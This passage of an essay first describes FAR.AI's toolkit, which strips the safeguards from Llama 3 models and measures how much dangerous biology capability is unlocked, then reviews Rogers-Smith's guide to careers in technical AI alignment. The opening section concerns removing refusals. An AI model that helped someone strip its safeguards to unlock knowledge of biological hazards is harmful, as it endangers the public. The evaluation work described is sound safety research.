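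FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, has turned the simpler version of the test into software. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025) describes a package that strips a model's safeguards and compares the model before and after. The researchers tried it on five Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. They measured accuracy (a) as the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology that a model answered correctly, and compliance (c) as how readily it went along with dangerous requests on the same subject. They multiplied the two:

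effective dangerous capability = a × c

The product is low for a model that knows a lot but refuses, and also for one that agrees to everything but knows little. The safety gap is how much the product rises when the safeguards come off:

safety gap = (a × c after removal) − (a × c before removal)

The larger Llama 3 models answered more of the biology questions correctly. The models tended to refuse the dangerous requests when the safeguards were in place and mostly complied without them. The gap between the models with and without safeguards therefore widened as the models grew.

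An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a small model answers 40% of the questions correctly and a large one 80%, and removing the safeguards raises compliance from 10% to 90% in both. The gap is 0.32 for the small model and 0.64 for the large one, although the refusals were equally easy to remove. This somewhat supports the premise that later models will be more dangerous, at least where they are also larger and know more.

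The measure is still rough. A model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing, and knowing the right answer doesn't show that it could guide someone through laboratory work. The researchers warn that their datasets are small and may not bring out everything a model can do, and that the package includes only two ways of removing safeguards. They published the package for anyone to use, whereas the Palisade teams had withheld their methods. The safety gap also doesn't compare the model with a search engine, so a developer who found a wide gap would still need a trial like those Ladish described to learn how much harm the model would add.

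## The guide to careers in technical AI alignment

Rogers-Smith published *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* in June 2022, more than a year before the papers he wrote with colleagues at Palisade Research. An online bibliography wrongly dates the guide to 16 August 2023, but 80,000 Hours had already thanked him for it in July.

He begins by warning readers that alignment research may not be the best job for them. He thinks a few people do most of the good in any field, so great work in AI policy or security is probably worth more than mediocre work on alignment. He expects to be wrong about some things, and wouldn't be surprised if some people thought the guide did more harm than good, for instance by pushing readers towards or away from a PhD.

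### Two ways of dividing the work

Rogers-Smith copied almost all of his classification of alignment jobs from a career FAQ by Rohin Shah. Shah divides researchers partly by responsibility. Research leads choose and direct projects, and are valuable mainly for choosing well, while research contributors carry out other people's projects, and are valuable mainly for doing it quickly. The roles overlap, since leads still do some of the work and contributors still make decisions about how to proceed. DeepMind called leads research scientists and contributors research engineers, while OpenAI and Anthropic called everyone a member of technical staff.

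The other division is by method. Empirical researchers experiment on existing machine-learning systems, as Rogers-Smith and his co-authors later did with Llama 2-Chat. Theoretical researchers mostly think and write. Some of their work is mathematical and produces a theorem or a new framework. The rest is conceptual and closer to philosophy, with arguments that are rarely conclusive. Theorists can seldom use experiments to find their mistakes, so they need especially good research taste, meaning judgement about which questions are worth pursuing.

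This gives four kinds of job, but there were hardly any jobs for contributors to theoretical research. In May 2022, the guide listed only one organisation that hired them, the Alignment Research Center.

Rogers-Smith has no strong view on whether empirical or theoretical work is more valuable. He thinks most people in the field see good work to be done in both, so a beginner can choose by personal fit. But he says anyone who can become a lead and set good, original research agendas should do that. He calls this a high bar and names Paul Christiano and Chris Olah as people who have met it.

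### Tests of fit

Capable people often misjudge how good they are or could become, so Rogers-Smith offers some more objective signs.

| Kind of work | Rough sign of fit |
|---|---|
| Empirical research lead | Publications good enough for a top-20 machine-learning PhD programme: about one workshop paper as first author and one major conference paper as third author |
| Empirical research contributor | Able to reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours |
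| Theoretical research | Could have entered a top PhD programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science, after a first degree spent aiming for one |

The test for contributors comes from DeepMind, which said it would probably want to interview anyone who passed it and shared its interests. The test for leads is less direct, because it measures whether someone could get a place to learn research. Rogers-Smith also admits that getting two publications before the final year of a degree takes luck, so a student who falls short hasn't learned much about their ability to lead projects.

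For theory, he also suggests spending about 50 hours reading about one topic in alignment, then about 50 hours trying to say something new about it. He tells readers not to worry if they produce little, because the aim is to find out whether they enjoy the work and whether it feels productive.

He also suggests asking experienced people for an honest opinion and making it easy for them to give a discouraging one, for example by telling them how helpful it would be to switch to something more suitable sooner.

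### Whether to do a PhD

A PhD is the usual route to becoming a research lead, but Shah's classification mentions ten people without a PhD who were doing a lead's work in April 2022 and were clearly worth funding. Rogers-Smith thinks a future lead mainly needs a great researcher as a mentor and a good place to practise, and that people find these most often in a PhD and sometimes in industry.

He says most of the disagreement about PhDs is over how well they teach the skills that alignment research needs, and the rest is over AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when someone will build AGI. The main benefit of a PhD comes after graduation, when the researcher can set an agenda and pursue it. If AGI is 5 years away, a student who starts now will graduate at about the time it arrives and probably won't have done any useful work. If it is 15 years away, the student will have about 10 years to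 use the training.

80,000 Hours borrowed much of Rogers-Smith's advice for its 2023 career review but concluded that the choice "doesn't depend (much) on timelines". It gives several reasons:

- how well a path suits someone usually matters more than a delay of a few years
- forecasts of AI progress are very uncertain, which lowers the expected cost of waiting
- a student can do useful research during the PhD, and can drop out if AI arrives sooner than expected.

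The main question is whether a student's own research is useful. On the 5-year forecast, Rogers-Smith assumes that it mostly isn't. 80,000 Hours is right that a student with a good topic and supervisor loses little time. But many students work on topics unrelated to safety, and for them a short timeline is still a strong reason not to start.

Rogers-Smith suggests that people who can't decide between research and engineering try research first, because publications help with both PhD and engineering applications, while engineering experience helps less with a PhD application. He also warns that PhDs make some people miserable, particularly those who need structure or regular feedback. He says a supportive supervisor is especially important for anyone with depression, anxiety or ADHD.

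### When a person needs views of their own

Rogers-Smith describes forming your own view as building a detailed argument from reasonable beliefs about the world to a conclusion such as "this research could reduce the risk of extinction", without relying on someone else's authority. He thinks this matters because the field has few ready-made projects and researchers disagree about nearly everything. He writes that most of them consider most alignment research other than their own to be somewhere between useless and harmful.

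He quotes Shah's complaint that newcomers spend a few minutes or hours working out why other people are doing a kind of research, then do that research for years without checking the reasoning. Shah expects this to make much of their work far less useful than it could be.

How soon a person needs such views depends on how much control they have over their work. A lead needs them, and a student should have thought carefully about alignment before choosing a PhD topic. A contributor may never need them. DeepMind was willing to talk to engineers who knew only the basics, such as why AI systems with very different final goals might pursue the same intermediate ones. Engineers like these have to trust their employer to choose worthwhile research.

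### One engineer's route

A hypothetical software engineer who has built payment systems for eight years but never trained a neural network could follow the guide by first asking whether she could do better work in another area, such as security. If she still preferred alignment, she could immediately apply for engineering jobs that need no machine learning, such as tidying a research team's code so that its experiments run faster. Rogers-Smith quotes Anthropic's view that "ML is the easy bit, we can teach that," while long coding experience is hard to find.

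She could then try a test from Andy Jones of Anthropic, which is whether she could add a feature to a major machine-learning library, or fix a serious bug in it, given a few weeks. If so, she should apply to Anthropic. She would learn much less from failing, because Jones was describing somebody who could contribute in their first week rather than one who could learn to.

If she fails, she would learn basic deep learning and then practise by reproducing published work. Rogers-Smith suggests she start with a small language model built from existing code, then write the network herself. Because this might take a couple of hundred hours, he suggests she send a plan to a lab she wants to join and ask for comments. She would publish her code with an account of what she had learned, so that employers could give her credit for the work. She could also apply for money to cover her time. Rogers-Smith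 thinks people ask for funding too rarely, and the application to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for this kind of study, takes an hour or two.

She wants to build things more than she wants to do research, so she would skip the PhD. If she later wanted to lead projects, she could move towards that role from inside a company. For now, her most important decision would be whom to work for.

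### Getting good without doing harm

Rogers-Smith advises people to spend the first few years after university becoming excellent at something, wherever they'll grow fastest, because most of their impact will come later. This often means working outside alignment for a while, since the field is short of mentors and most good mentoring happens elsewhere.

He sees two dangers in this. One is that people build their skills by advancing AI capabilities, making AI systems more powerful without making them safer. He thinks scaling up large language models is "probably pretty bad", while improving some statistical methods is harmless or slightly useful. But he notes that Anthropic considers frontier capabilities work necessary for good alignment research, and says he doesn't know how coherent the distinction is.

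The other danger is that people plan to move to alignment later and never do it, or settle into research that sounds relevant but can't reduce the risk. This can happen even on a safety team. Rogers-Smith advises them to keep forming views about alignment, consult people who know more, and seriously reconsider the job after building some skills.

That remedy suits future research leads better than engineers. Engineers can get hired with little knowledge of alignment, and their skills also help make models more powerful. They may therefore be the most likely to advance capabilities by accident and the least prepared to notice.

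Rogers-Smith warns about drift at labs that claim to care about safety, then writes that working at Anthropic, DeepMind, Redwood Research (a safety nonprofit) or OpenAI "seems like a safe bet though". One commenter accepted Redwood but was very surprised by the other three, which they called the leading capabilities organisations. The commenter asked whether Rogers-Smith meant only the safety teams there and wanted him to say so, because the guide seemed to have become the standard thing to send people. Rogers-Smith doesn't appear to have replied, but he may well have meant safety teams, since his next sentence discusses what to do "outside of safety teams" at other companies.

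80,000 Hours is more cautious. Its career review names Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as probably the top three companies in which to learn empirical research, but adds that working at a leading AI company carries some risk of doing harm. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, written as of summer 2024, says that some roles at these companies might be among the best for reducing risks. 80,000 Hours also consulted eleven experts for its *Anonymous advice* on jobs that advance capabilities, and one thought that effective altruists generally worry too much about speeding up AI.

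At the other extreme, *Several promising software engineers have asked me* always advises software engineers against joining such companies. It argues that their main product is research that hastens superhuman AI, and that none of them is on track to make it safe. If so, there is little reason to make an exception for safety teams. "Safe bet" was too simple either way, because readers who reject this premise still have to judge each job separately.

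### Earlier writing on groups and burnout

Rogers-Smith had put future impact ahead of immediate results before. In an Effective Altruism Forum comment on how student groups should spend their time, he cited his earlier post *A Model of an EA Group*. He argued there that helping a few people all the way to high-impact work is more important than moving every member one step forward. Because groups have limited time, he wanted them to prioritize career planning and one-to-one meetings over charity projects. He also worried that projects would steer students towards whatever they could easily try, such as fundraising, when experience in AI safety was much harder for an undergraduate to get.

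His warnings about mental health come from experience. In *You are probably underestimating how good self-love can be*, published in November 2021, he says he had planned a PhD in machine learning partly because he thought it would make him worthwhile. He had also avoided studying AI safety because seeing how little he knew made him feel worthless. Once he felt worthwhile without the PhD, he dropped the plan and could think more freely about what to do. In a later forum comment, Rogers-Smith says the danger for him was allowing himself to care only about saving the world. The career guide has a section on burnout, where he says he doesn't feel very qualified to advise on it.

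### What the guide leaves out

Another commenter thought the classification of jobs left out two kinds of specialist. The first was social scientists, because anyone trying to build honest AI soon has to decide what counts as acceptable evidence, a question other fields have long studied. The second was people who can hire, train and manage the workers who write or rate examples for a model. Llama 2-Chat's safety training relied on a large hired workforce, which supports the second suggestion.

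Rogers-Smith admits that the guide is weak on theory. "I don't know that much about theoretical work, sorry," he writes, and he repeats this under almost every heading that follows. He asks theorists to help him improve the section. For conceptual research, his best guess is that working with a strong researcher is better than doing a good PhD, which is better than working alone. He considers theory a much riskier career than machine learning because it builds fewer skills that other employers want and earns less credibility outside the alignment community.

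### Later versions and influence

80,000 Hours thanked Rogers-Smith and also drew on his guide. Its 2023 review keeps both of the guide's distinctions and repeats the DeepMind and Anthropic hiring tests, but lengthens the theory exercise to between 10 and 100 hours for each half. It also refers readers to his recommendations for a linear algebra textbook and papers to reproduce. An older 80,000 Hours review, *AI safety researcher career review*, eventually called his guide its "top recommendation" for people who already knew the field well.

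BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, republished the guide as an article and a narrated podcast, crediting Rogers-Smith "with minor updates by Adam Jones". One update put BlueDot's own alignment course in place of the introductory reading Rogers-Smith had recommended in the opening. People were still linking to the original in June 2026.

### What has dated

Some of the programmes have closed or changed. The deadline for Redwood's machine-learning bootcamp had already passed, but Rogers-Smith recommended it in the hope of future rounds. 80,000 Hours now describes it in the past tense, though people can still ask for the teaching materials. He also suggested MATS as a way to learn how a conceptual researcher sees the problem. Its mentors now work mainly on empirical research, so it suits that purpose less well.

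For 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI safety organisations answered questions about hiring, including which programmes best prepare people. They mentioned BlueDot's courses most often, followed by the Talos Fellowship and then MATS.

Competition for places has changed more than the list of programmes. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people worked on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI in 2022. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in the field in 2026, and many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Yet many tend to take fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that the number of places is not the only limit.

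In BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers said they struggled most to find people who could own and lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk. This fits Rogers-Smith's advice to become excellent before specialising, but it is discouraging for someone with little to show beyond a finished course. His advice to publish finished work has held up better. The hiring managers wanted a strong record, which could be a few impressive projects. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes organisations sorting through growing numbers of applications, some prepared with AI.

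The guide's emphasis on programming skill is now its least certain part. Rogers-Smith expected every empirical contributor to be a strong programmer, and *AGI safety career advice* also treats coding as a much more important prerequisite than advanced mathematics. In *How to get good at something useful*, 80,000 Hours says it told many people to learn to code ten years earlier, but now calls the question "much more ambiguous". When it wrote that, the best models could already do short, real-world coding tasks better than most human experts, and models have since taken on much longer ones.

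This affects contributors more than leads, because contributors are valued mainly for carrying out projects quickly. It may also weaken the hiring tests, since an applicant who reproduces a paper with a model's help shows less of their own programming ability. But a person still has to choose the paper and notice when the results are wrong. The hypothetical engineer's eight years of experience would help her notice wrong results, even if a model wrote most of the code.
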